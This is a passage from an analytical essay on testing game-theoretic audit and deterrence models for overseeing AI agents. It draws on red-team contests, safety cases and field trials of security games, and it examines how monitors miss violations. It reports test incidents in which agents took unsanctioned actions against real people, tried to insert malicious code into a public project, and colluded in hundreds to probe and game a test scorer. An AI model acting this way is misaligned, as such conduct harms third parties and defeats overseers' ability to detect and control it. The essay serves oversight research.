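The company can time its reviewers and test them on planted violations before a contest begins. Other numbers are easy to estimate circularly, from the same results the model is meant to predict. Suppose the company catches 20 violations and divides by a detection probability of 0.4 to estimate that there were 50. If it then "predicts" that it catches 40% of 50, the prediction can't fail, because the 50 was calculated from the 20 it caught.

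Splitting the data into two parts helps only if the company doesn't adjust the model after seeing the second part. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, describe hydrologists who tune a model on half of their data and then compare it with the other half. The model typically fits the second half poorly, so the hydrologists tune it again. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that this second step is just more calibration and call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". The company would be doing the same thing if it predicted no violations, saw many, and lowered its assumed penalty from 4 to 1. It would need new data to test the new penalty, since it chose that penalty to explain the violations it had already seen.

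Payoffs are the hardest parameters to fix in advance, because the evidence for them is how the agent responds to audits. If the company fits the payoffs to the agent's behavior under two audit policies, it should write down its prediction for a third policy before trying it.

### Who the test adversary stands for

If the red team is a fair sample of what the agent would do, a prediction based on its results can turn out too high or too low. If the red team is only known to be at least as dangerous as the agent, the prediction is an upper limit. If the red team's best attack succeeds 45% of the time, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would show that the limit was wrong, but one that succeeded 10% of the time would be compatible with it. When the company doesn't know whether the red team or the agent is more dangerous, it can't learn much about the model from either result.

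A red team that attacks every time can test only the detection part of the game. Suppose the model predicts that the blue team will catch 40 of 100 attempts, and the team catches 41. A rival model in which the agent ignores audits also predicts 40, because the red team has no choice about whether to attack. The result supports the company's detection probability but doesn't favor either model's account of the agent's choices.

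The company could let the red team decide whether to attack and pay its members according to the payoffs in the game. This would test whether people respond to those incentives, but it would provide little evidence about the agent unless the company had some reason to think the agent responds as people do.

### Which assumption a failure refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, known as auxiliary hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is false. Suppose the blue team catches 25 attempts instead of the predicted 40. If the prediction were right, a result this low would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. But the cause may be that the monitor ranked the violations badly, the reviewers were tired, or the red team knew more about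 the monitor than the company intended.

The company's records can often help identify the source of the error. The company expected the monitor to send 50 of the 100 violations to reviewers, who would recognise 40. If 50 reached the reviewers and they recognised 25, the assumed audit accuracy was wrong. If only 31 reached them and they recognised 25, the reviewers did about as well as expected and the shortfall came from the monitor.

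Failures that concern the agent's choices are harder to trace, but calibration helps there too. Suppose the company is 70% confident that its agent responds to the detection probability and 50% confident that its other assumptions, including the payoffs, are all true. It predicts that doubling its audits will nearly end violations, but they continue after it does so. If the prediction could succeed only when all the assumptions were true, and the two doubts are independent, the company's confidence that the agent responds should fall from 70% to 54%. If it had been 95% confident in the other assumptions, the same failure should have reduced its confidence that the agent responds to 10%.

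Measuring more of the parameters makes a failed prediction more informative, because it leaves fewer explanations other than a flaw in the model. This is probably the best argument for partial calibration, but one can still blame almost any failure on a wrong guess about the payoffs.

Modellers can use such excuses indefinitely. Oreskes and colleagues note that scientists routinely modify models to fit conflicting data, and that philosophers still disagree about when they should stop. The company can still decide beforehand when it will stop. For example, it could commit to dropping the deterrence argument if violations don't halve after it doubles its audits and the records show that the audits worked.

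### Agreement with data in an open system

Oreskes and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify a model of an open system, one whose inputs and outside influences are only partly known. Their examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, but they expect the same to be true of many economic and artificial intelligence models. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in a model can cancel out.

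The software company could easily make errors that cancel. It believes that the monitor sends half of violations to reviewers, who recognise 80% of them. If the monitor actually sends 80% and the reviewers recognise half, the detection probability is still 40%, and the results of every contest under the current system will match the model's predictions. The company might then buy a monitor that sends every violation to reviewers, expecting to catch 80% of violations, but it would catch only 50%.

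Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' forecasts against later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Such forecasts typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or didn't foresee a change in it. In several of the reviewed cases, they had calibrated the model on a short record that missed much of the natural variation. A company that calibrates its game on one month's contest runs a similar risk.

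This is a strong objection to calling a model proven, but a much weaker one to testing it. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a failed prediction shows that something is wrong with a model, and that a model becomes more probable as it agrees with more, and more varied, observations. Rykiel (1996) cites some modellers who think that models can be validated and others who think that they can only be invalidated. On any of these views, the company learns more by changing the monitor, the reviewers and the red team between contests than by repeating the same contest.

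### Worst-case claims and good behaviour

The worst-case game supports only the conditional claim that if an adversary attacks as effectively as it can, the company's expected loss won't exceed a certain amount. With one audit to divide between the payment code and the login code, that amount was 2.86 per attack. A year of good behaviour can't confirm this claim, because an agent that never attacks will cause no loss whether the audits are excellent or useless.

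The company can test the claim by having a red team supply the attacks. If the red team causes an average loss of 5 over many attempts, the claim is false, and the company has misjudged the harms or the audits. If the average is 2.5, this search has found no better attack, and how strongly that supports the claim depends on how good the search was.

### False assumptions that predict well

A defender of the game could reply that its assumptions don't have to be true. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots by supposing that he works out the angles with formulas, even though he doesn't. Similarly, an AI agent might behave *as if* it weighed gains against penalties.

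I think this reply works for a model that has already predicted well on the kind of question the company is asking. It is much less convincing for a new policy. Friedman himself pointed out that the formula for objects falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, so its users have to know where it applies.

Suppose training has made the agent commit fewer violations whenever its instructions mention an audit, whatever the audit rate. The game would correctly predict that violations fall when the company first announces audits, but it would wrongly predict a further fall when the company raises the announced rate from 25% to 50%. The company could not have anticipated this error from the first result.

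### Testing a number, a structure or a decision

Whether the model is testable depends on what the company wants to test. It can test a *parameter* by checking one number, such as whether reviewers recognise 80% of planted violations. It can test the *structure* of the game by checking whether the players respond to changes as the game predicts, whatever the exact numbers are. And it can test the model's *use in a decision* by checking whether it chooses better audit policies with the model than without it.

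A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. If the company estimates a detection probability of 40% and the true value is 30%, the estimate is clearly wrong, but the 50 reviews still deter the agent in the example, because deterrence needs only 20%. If the estimate is 22% and the true value is 18%, the error is smaller, but a perfectly rational agent violates every time.

The company could test the decision by using the model's audit policy on half of its projects and a simple rule, such as reading the changes with the highest scores, on the other half. It would then compare the two halves on the cost of audits plus the harm done. Both halves would need the same extra random audits, because counting only detected violations would favour whichever policy missed more.

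Several of the model's predictions about structure could turn out to be false. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent follows quantal response and that the adversary in the last row knows the company's policy.

| Change | What the game predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty rises and the company keeps its audit rate fixed | Violations fall | Violations stay the same or rise |
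| The penalty rises and the company always takes its cheaper option | Audits fall and violations stay the same | Violations fall as well |
| The audit budget rises and the agent knows | Violations fall | Violations stay the same or rise |
| The audit budget rises and the agent has no way of knowing | Violations stay the same | Violations fall |
| The company randomises which target it audits | The loss per attack falls from 4 to 2.86 | The loss stays at 4 |

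Rauhut's laboratory experiment already counts against the second row for people, because offending fell when punishment rose. For AI models, the nearest evidence on audit budgets comes from *Propensity Inference*, where hinting at human review had a weak effect. That is a poor sign for the game, though the hint was too vague to be a clean test.

The model's prediction about penalties is sharper. In the quantal response formula, the penalty p and the detection probability d affect the violation rate only through the product (g + p)d. Doubling d from 0.4 to 0.8 should therefore cut the violation rate from 11.9% to 0.25%, and so should raising the penalty from 4 to 9. If better detection reduced violations but the higher penalty did not, this version of the game would be wrong whatever the value of λ. The test requires a penalty of known size, which researchers can set in training but a company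 can't easily set for a finished agent.

The prediction about randomising is the easiest to test, since it needs only a red team. Against an informed adversary, about fifty independent attacks on each policy would be enough to distinguish a loss of 4 from one of 2.86. The game predicts the opposite result for an adversary that doesn't adapt. If the red team always attacks the payment code, guarding that code all the time cuts the loss to zero, while randomising leaves it at 2.86. The company should therefore test each policy against both a red team that knows the policy and one that doesn't.

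### Where the model would enter a safety case

Developers could use a calibrated game as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

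A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The software company might claim that its agent can't do serious harm, that oversight would catch an attempt, or that the agent won't try. The worst-case game is relevant to the claim that oversight would catch an attempt, and the deterrence game is relevant to the claim that the agent won't try.

The two games require very different detection probabilities. Suppose the company withdraws the agent the first time it catches a violation. At a detection probability of 40%, an agent determined to do harm has a 60% chance of succeeding at its first attempt. To cut this to 1%, the company would need a detection probability of 99%, whereas deterrence in the example needs only 20%. A deterrence argument depends on the payoffs, which are the least tested part of the model, but its lower requirement makes it tempting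 for a company with a mediocre monitor.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because new capabilities add complexity and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. The software company would therefore need a separate case for its agent.

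Some of the guidelines concern numbers that a game-theoretic model would use. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants monitors with high recall (a low miss rate) for known kinds of misbehaviour, and wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The Indian Express adds that developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests, which bears on whether behaviour in a test represents behaviour elsewhere.

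Other guidelines would make it harder to explain away a failure. 卜 recommends that a second staff member write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. If a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the developer should start a plan to pause every affected run.

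In a dissent report, a critic could point out that the software company's deterrence argument fails if the penalty is less than 1.5 times the gain, and ask what evidence the company has that the penalty is larger than that.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases. The company also arranged for outside assessors to complement them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research is to assess: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, since a lack of known attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed any attempts.

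The assessors' access is in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint by Apollo's head of research that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If the complaint is right, Apollo could check some of the evidence for one model but would have little basis for judging how OpenAI's other models behave in internal use.

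## Testing predictions against a fresh red team

The software company can find out whether its calibrated game predicts anything by forecasting a contest that hasn't happened yet. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the model and all its parameters.
2. Choose a new audit budget or a new task.
3. Publish the attack success rate that the model predicts, with an interval and a rule for scoring it.
4. Recruit a red team that had no part in the calibration.
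5. Run the contest and score the forecast.

### Choosing what to predict

Suppose the company has bought a better monitor. In contests with the first red team, it flagged 99% of violations and 1% of harmless changes, or about 110 changes a month. The company plans to raise its audit budget from 50 reviews a month to 220, so that two engineers can read every flagged change. Each engineer recognises 80% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will recognise 96% of the violations they read, and the system will catch 0.99 × 0.96, or 95%, of all violations. The model therefore predicts an attack success rate of 5%.

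The prediction for the new budget depends on how often two engineers miss the same violation, which the old contests did not test because they never assigned two engineers to the same change. A rival model in which the second engineer misses 40% of the violations that the first one missed, instead of 20%, fits the old results just as well but predicts a success rate of 9% under the new budget. Another contest with 50 reviews could not distinguish between the two models, however many attempts the red team made.

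*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about testing whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way. A high success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative unless the competing hypotheses predict different rates.

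Kaur also notes that an observed rate depends on the attackers' procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, as well as on the AI model. The company should fix all of these in advance, including how many hours the red team gets, what it knows about the monitor and when the contest ends. Otherwise the company could blame a bad result on giving the team too much time. Medicine adopted a similar discipline after disasters such as thalidomide, and regulators now expect trials to be large enough to detect a problem and registered before they start.

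The red team shouldn't see the forecast, because the calculation behind it would reveal where the company expects to be weak. The company can leave a copy with the referee or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that lets anyone check later that the forecast hasn't changed.

The test needs a fresh team because the 99% is the monitor's catch rate on the first team's violations. Other attackers may write violations that look different, and one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the test cases were produced. The engineers can stay the same because they are part of the system being tested, but they shouldn't know which week the contest runs, or they may read more carefully than usual.

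### Eighteen successes in 200 attempts

Suppose the new red team makes 200 attempts and 18 of them succeed, a rate of 9%. If the true rate were exactly 5% and the attempts were independent, the company should expect 10 successes, and 95% of such contests would produce between 4 and 16. The chance of 18 or more would be 1.2%, so on those assumptions the forecast has failed.

The company can also compare the forecast with the rival model's. Eighteen successes are about 16 times as probable at a 9% success rate as at 5%, so the result is strong evidence that the engineers share blind spots. Ten successes would have favoured the 5% forecast by about ten to one. The comparison is fair only if the company wrote down the rival's prediction before the contest.

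The 1.2% figure is correct only if the 5% is exact, but the company calculated the 5% from estimates. If those estimates are about as uncertain as a rate based on 10 successes in 200 earlier attempts, the 95% interval for the new contest widens to 3–20 successes, which includes 18.

Differences between teams also make the result less conclusive. Suppose half of all red teams succeed in 9% of their attempts and the other half in 1%, so that the average is still 5%. If the company recruits five teams to make 40 attempts each, four or five of them may happen to come from the better half.

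| Assumption behind the 5% forecast | 95% interval for successes | Chance of 18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is exact and attempts are independent | 4 to 16 | 1.2% |
| The rate is an estimate from 200 earlier attempts | 3 to 20 | 7% |
| The average is exact, but five teams differ in skill | 2 to 20 | 7% |
| The average is exact, but 20 teams differ in skill | 4 to 17 | 2.5% |

The same 18 successes are therefore clear evidence against the forecast in the first row but only weak evidence against it in the second and third. The company should publish the interval that matches its actual design, spread the attempts over many teams, and report each team's successes separately. If one team accounts for 14 of the 18, the company has mainly learned that this team found something the others didn't.

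An interval can also be so wide that no plausible result would fall outside it. A forecast of "between 0 and 40%" would have passed this contest but wouldn't help anyone choose an audit budget. A bad forecast can also pass if the contest is too small. If the true rate were 9%, 200 independent attempts would still produce between 4 and 16 successes 37% of the time. With 500 attempts at that true rate, a forecast of 5% would pass only about 7% of the time.

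Even a forecast that passes applies only to this kind of red team, not to the best possible attack.

### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

Security games are the best-documented precedent for using such a model outside the laboratory, because planners have used them against real adversaries. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012), written by researchers and US Coast Guard staff, describes a system that has scheduled boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The Coast Guard can't guard every ferry terminal and fuel dock around the clock, so PROTECT treats patrol scheduling as a Stackelberg game, in which the Coast Guard chooses a random patrol schedule first and a terrorist then responds.

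Earlier systems of this kind assumed a perfectly rational attacker. As far as its developers knew, PROTECT was the first deployed system to assume quantal response instead. Part of the evidence for this choice came from the gate-opening game that Yang and colleagues ran with paid volunteers, in which each point was worth ten cents. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the quantal-response plan protected the targets better than the perfect-rationality plan in all seven versions of the game, and significantly better in five.

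The parameters for Boston came from expert judgement. Contracted risk analysts gave each target a value based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. The researchers made the game zero-sum, so the attacker's gain equalled the Coast Guard's loss. They set the effectiveness of each patrol activity according to how long the activity took.

Shieh and colleagues had no attacks from which to estimate λ, which measures how strongly the attacker responds to differences in payoff. Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who picks targets at random and one who is perfectly rational, and the researchers settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. The range is very wide, since an attacker is 1.6 times as likely to choose a target worth one point more at λ = 0.5 and 55 times as likely at λ = 4. They chose 1.5 because the patrol plan based on it gave the best average result across the range. This was a cautious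 design choice, not an estimate of how terrorists behave, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing λ remains a complex issue.

In simulations, the resulting plan outperformed one designed for a perfectly rational attacker over most of this range, and its advantage grew when crews sometimes failed to carry out the schedule. The simulated attackers followed quantal response, so these results show that the plan tolerates errors in λ but don't establish that real attackers choose this way.

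The Coast Guard also had human mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, assess the port from a terrorist's point of view before and after PROTECT came into use, and they reported that deterrence had improved. This is encouraging but falls well short of the test described above, because nobody had predicted the size of the improvement and the published accounts give no figures for it. The team wasn't fresh either, since its advice had helped persuade the researchers to drop the assumption of perfect rationality. The team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, which may explain some of the improvement.

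Crews reported more illicit activity after PROTECT arrived, and no reports had been documented before then. An and colleagues take this as support for the system. Better patrols could explain the increase, but so could more smuggling or more careful record-keeping.

The patrol records are better evidence, but for a more modest claim, that the Coast Guard carried out the policy. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and crews didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets more often. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable targets got steady attention. An overseer of AI also has to check that its policy is carried out.

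Users can easily mistake a random policy for a faulty one. One Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test and asked whether the program was broken. If each day's patrol starts at a random hour, chance alone will leave about two of the 24 hours unused in 60 days. An engineer who changed a random audit schedule to fill similar gaps would make it more predictable.

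### Fare dodgers in Los Angeles

In *Security Games in the Field* (2014), Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues tested game-theoretic schedules on the Los Angeles Metro. For 21 weekdays, a team of two officers checked tickets along a line of 22 stations for up to two hours a day. They followed a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a random schedule on the other 10. Officers could adjust the random schedule using their knowledge of the situation. The game-theoretic schedules averaged 15.52 captures per half hour, compared with 9.55 for the random schedules, a statistically significant difference.

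This is a good test of a decision because it compares the game's policy with a reasonable alternative in ordinary working conditions. But Delle Fave and colleagues published no forecast of the number of captures to compare with the 15.52. The game could have been badly wrong about how passengers respond to inspections and still have sent officers to the right stations. We also can't tell from captures whether fewer people dodged their fares.

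Two further trials provide much weaker evidence. In a counter-terrorism exercise, 80 officers protected ten stations, first with schedules made by people and then with schedules from the game. Observers filled in questionnaires every half hour and rated security higher under the game's schedules on 11 of 12 points. There was no attacker to catch, and the officers had already practiced for three hours when they switched to the game's schedules. In a two-day trial against crime, officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, but the trial had no other schedule for comparison.

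### Poachers in Uganda

Poaching, unlike terrorism in Boston, has left a long record of violations. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) used 13 years of ranger reports from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to test how well behavioural models predict where poachers will strike. The researchers divided the park into 2,522 one-square-kilometre cells. For each cell, they had data on the terrain, the density of animals, the distances to roads, water and villages, how much rangers had patrolled it and what the rangers had found there.

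The main competing model was CAPTURE, which belongs to the quantal-response family. Researchers had developed that family largely in laboratory games, and CAPTURE had already predicted poaching better than the models from it that were built in the laboratory. But CAPTURE's parameters came from field data, so the study doesn't show how well a model with parameters from laboratory data would predict behavior in the field.

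CAPTURE jointly estimates the chance that poachers attack a square and the chance that rangers notice the attack. Its fitting method mainly matched what the rangers had observed. It could do this fairly well even when its estimates of the attacks themselves were poor, and it sometimes predicted an almost certain attack in 80% of the squares. The software company could have the same problem, because it also has to estimate its violation rate and detection probability together.

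Kar and colleagues proposed a simpler system, INTERCEPT, in which five decision trees vote on each square. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a square is near a road. They fitted the models to data up to 2013 and tested them on 2014, then fitted them to data up to 2014 and tested them on 2015. In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of squares with known poaching that the model flagged. The score, which allows for poaching that rangers miss, is recall squared divided by the share of all squares that the model flagged.

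| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Score, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 | Score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 5.83 | 63% | 41% | 3.46 |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 3.52 | 13% | 63% | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE, using earlier patrols | 8% | 48% | 1.29 | 11% | 57% | 0.87 |
| Flag every square | 3% | 100% | 1.00 | 7% | 100% | 1.00 |

The third row matters most for forecasting. CAPTURE predicts attacks in the current period from patrols in that same period, which a forecaster doesn't yet know. The version that relied on earlier patrols did worse in 2015 than flagging the whole park.

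The results are weaker evidence against game theory than this suggests. Several standard machine-learning methods also scored below 1 in 2015, and every INTERCEPT component tree that Kar and colleagues scored separately did worse than CAPTURE in 2014. Kar and colleagues think the data were too sparse and noisy to support a complicated model, which is a problem for any theory with many parameters. Their own scores may also be somewhat too high. They removed about 10% of the data from the test sets because those cases contradicted the training data, which a real forecaster couldn't do. They also compared voting rules on the 2015 test data, and if they used that comparison to choose the winning rule, the test wasn't fully independent.

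They then sent rangers to two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where INTERCEPT predicted poaching but patrols had been rare. In a month the rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and an active snare. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, against a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. Nineteen of the 25 were traces of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, and without them the increase was about threefold instead of elevenfold. Because the trial had no low-risk areas for comparison, some of the increase may have come from more searching.

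Gholami, Ford and colleagues fixed this in a follow-up, *Taking it for a Test Drive*. They used a newer model to label 27 areas of the same park as high or low risk, and rangers then patrolled those areas for five months. The rangers found over three times as much snaring in the high-risk areas, and 12 times as much per kilometre walked. These ratios imply that the rangers walked about four times as far in the low-risk areas, so extra searching in the high-risk areas can't explain the result.

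*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports similar tests elsewhere. In Cambodia's Srepok sanctuary, rangers found no poaching in the low-risk areas despite comparable effort. The rangers apparently hadn't seen the predictions, which removes another possible source of bias.

These later trials come closest to the five steps. The researchers made their predictions first, chose areas where the model could be wrong, and then collected new data. The main shortcoming is that they predicted which areas would have more poaching but not how much rangers would find, so the trials tested only a ranking. An overseer could use a ranking to decide where to audit, but would need a rate to decide how many auditors to hire.

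The game also contributed little to these successes. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the project, describes one module that predicts poaching and a separate one that uses game theory to plan patrols. The Ugandan trials tested the predictions. In a field test of the patrol planner in Malaysia, patrollers found many signs of human and animal activity, but this doesn't confirm the planner's assumptions about how poachers respond to patrols.

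### From the laboratory to the field

In the laboratory, volunteers make many choices among a few targets and can see every payoff. Rangers have a few noisy observations spread over thousands of squares, and poachers may know little about current patrols. A model can describe the volunteers' choices accurately and still predict poaching badly, because the field data aren't good enough to estimate its parameters precisely. The software company should be wary of using a λ estimated from a laboratory game or a red-team contest to predict what its agent will do at work. It should also compare the game's forecasts with simple alternatives, such as assuming that next month will be like this month.

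Even a model fitted to field data can go out of date. Rangers in Uganda changed how they collected data in 2015, and CAPTURE's score fell from 3.52 to 1.08. AI developers replace their models and monitors much more often than parks change how they collect data.

Rangers in the wildlife trials could also find violations they had missed earlier, which an overseer of AI may be unable to do. Snares stay in place until someone removes them, so a ranger who misses one this week can find it the next. Smugglers also leave cargo and witnesses. If an AI agent disguises a violation well enough to pass both the monitor and the reviewers, the company records it as harmless work and may have no reason to look at it again. Years of such records could make a poor game-theoretic model look accurate.

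A red-team contest avoids this problem because the referee knows about every attempt, including those nobody caught. The company can therefore score a forecast of its detection probability more reliably than rangers can score a forecast of poaching. The contest can't give the same certainty about violations the agent commits of its own accord.

### The missing forecasts for AI oversight

No AI oversight study seems to have published a game-theoretic model's prediction of the success rate before a new red team played. The nearest case is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker rated how detectable each attack was before the audits. The ratings correlated moderately with how well human auditors did (r = 0.53). Such ratings can rank attacks, but they don't give a success rate, and they came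 from the attacker's judgement instead of a model with measured parameters.

OpenAI's simulated deployments produced rates that the researchers could check after a model's release, but the simulations involved no red team or game.

The missing step would take little extra work for anyone who already plans a second contest with new attackers. The blue team would have to write down its predicted success rate, the interval around that rate and at least one rival prediction before the first attempt.

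## Testing predictions against deployment incidents

A red team attacks because it is told to, so even a well-run contest can't show whether the agent misbehaves in ordinary work as often as the game-theoretic model predicts. That evidence has to come from incidents, meaning violations that agents commit without being asked and that somebody notices. Several came to light in 2026, mostly in tests rather than everyday use.

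### What a single case can refute

One incident refutes a claim that something can't happen, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim that something is rare. If the software company claims in its safety case that its agent never violates when it knows the detection probability is 40%, a single deliberate violation by an informed agent makes the claim false. If the company instead believes that the violation rate is 0.001%, it should expect about a 10% chance of at least one violation in a month of 10,000 changes, so one violation would be only mildly surprising.

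To calculate a rate from incidents, the company needs to define what counts as an incident, have a way to find the cases it missed, and know the number of changes in which a violation could have happened. For example, an agent that follows quantal response with λ = 5 commits violations in 0.67% of changes when the detection probability is 40%. The company should then catch about 27 violations in 10,000 changes and about five in 2,000. Catching five would therefore closely match the forecast if there were 2,000 changes, but would be far below it if there were 10,000.

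### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

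This result comes from tests, not deployment, and AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests. The task was offensive, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it had deliberately given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The software company's agent would rarely face all these conditions at once.

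Even for AISI's own conditions, the 8.2% depends on which models it ran most often.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they assume independent runs, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

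The count also depends on the unit. AISI catalogued 19 actions in those 10 runs, most of them from one sustained effort by one agent. The AI Incident Database records the whole episode as one incident, *Incident 1633* (2026). The same events therefore count as 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and forecasters have to specify which unit they are predicting.

The tests could still have been a good check on a forecast for the same conditions. For example, if a forecast of unsanctioned action in 1% of such runs had been correct, the chance of seeing it in ten or more of 122 independent runs would have been less than one in a million.

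### Replaying an incident

Researchers can learn more from an incident by rerunning part of it. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce, because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If researchers replay the same moment many times, they can estimate how often each output occurs.

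*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports such an experiment by Anthropic. In replays started from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 100 reaches it, attacks begun there add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall attack rate.

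Replays are most useful when researchers change one condition at a time. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the edit didn't reduce the attack rate. The result is hard to interpret because the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. Still, it suggests that clearer information about the target would not have been enough to stop the attack.

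The same method could test deterrence. Researchers would replay the decision with different stated chances of detection and a stated penalty. If a model attacked in 83% of replays whether the stated chance of detection was 10% or 90%, a deterrence argument would be very hard to defend for that model in that situation.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

The audit game assumes a single agent that makes its choices alone, which doesn't fit the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

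Of the 1,200 agents that had joined the shared message board, 700 (58%) took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how likely an agent is to attack, because the agents influenced one another. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The attack was closer to one event with hundreds of participants than to 700 independent violations, and a company that treated it as 700 data points would be far too confident in its estimates.

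Communication also changes what agents know about the audit policy. An agent that sees only its own last 20 changes has a poor estimate of the audit rate. If 1,200 agents pooled 20 changes each, they would know a 25% rate to within about half a percentage point. Pooling makes deterrence more reliable when the policy is sound. But if one agent discovers a kind of violation that the reviewers don't recognise, every agent can use it, so the group's success rate moves towards that of the best strategy any member has found.

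A large group gives the overseer more chances to notice the attack. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.9%. The actual chance could be much lower, since agents that copy one another will tend to escape notice for the same reasons.

The motive that the investigators reported also fits the game poorly. They concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Early accounts had assumed that theft was the aim, and Platformer corrected its version after the investigation showed that the agents could already work out the answers. A modeller who relied on the early accounts would have treated the answers as the agents' payoff and wrongly predicted that protecting the answers better would remove the reason to attack.

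Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. Casheekar and Tangirala gave their simulated agents a shared reward, but here each agent had its own task to pass. A game in which every agent maximises its own score would not have predicted this risk-taking. A modeller could add a payoff for helping other agents, but the incident alone doesn't show how large that payoff should be.

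Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had, by accident, received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. This is easier to put into the game. In the audit game, harmless work is worth 0 to the agent. Suppose the agent can't complete its task honestly and counts a failed task as a loss of 1. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a violation is then better whenever

1 − 5d > −1,

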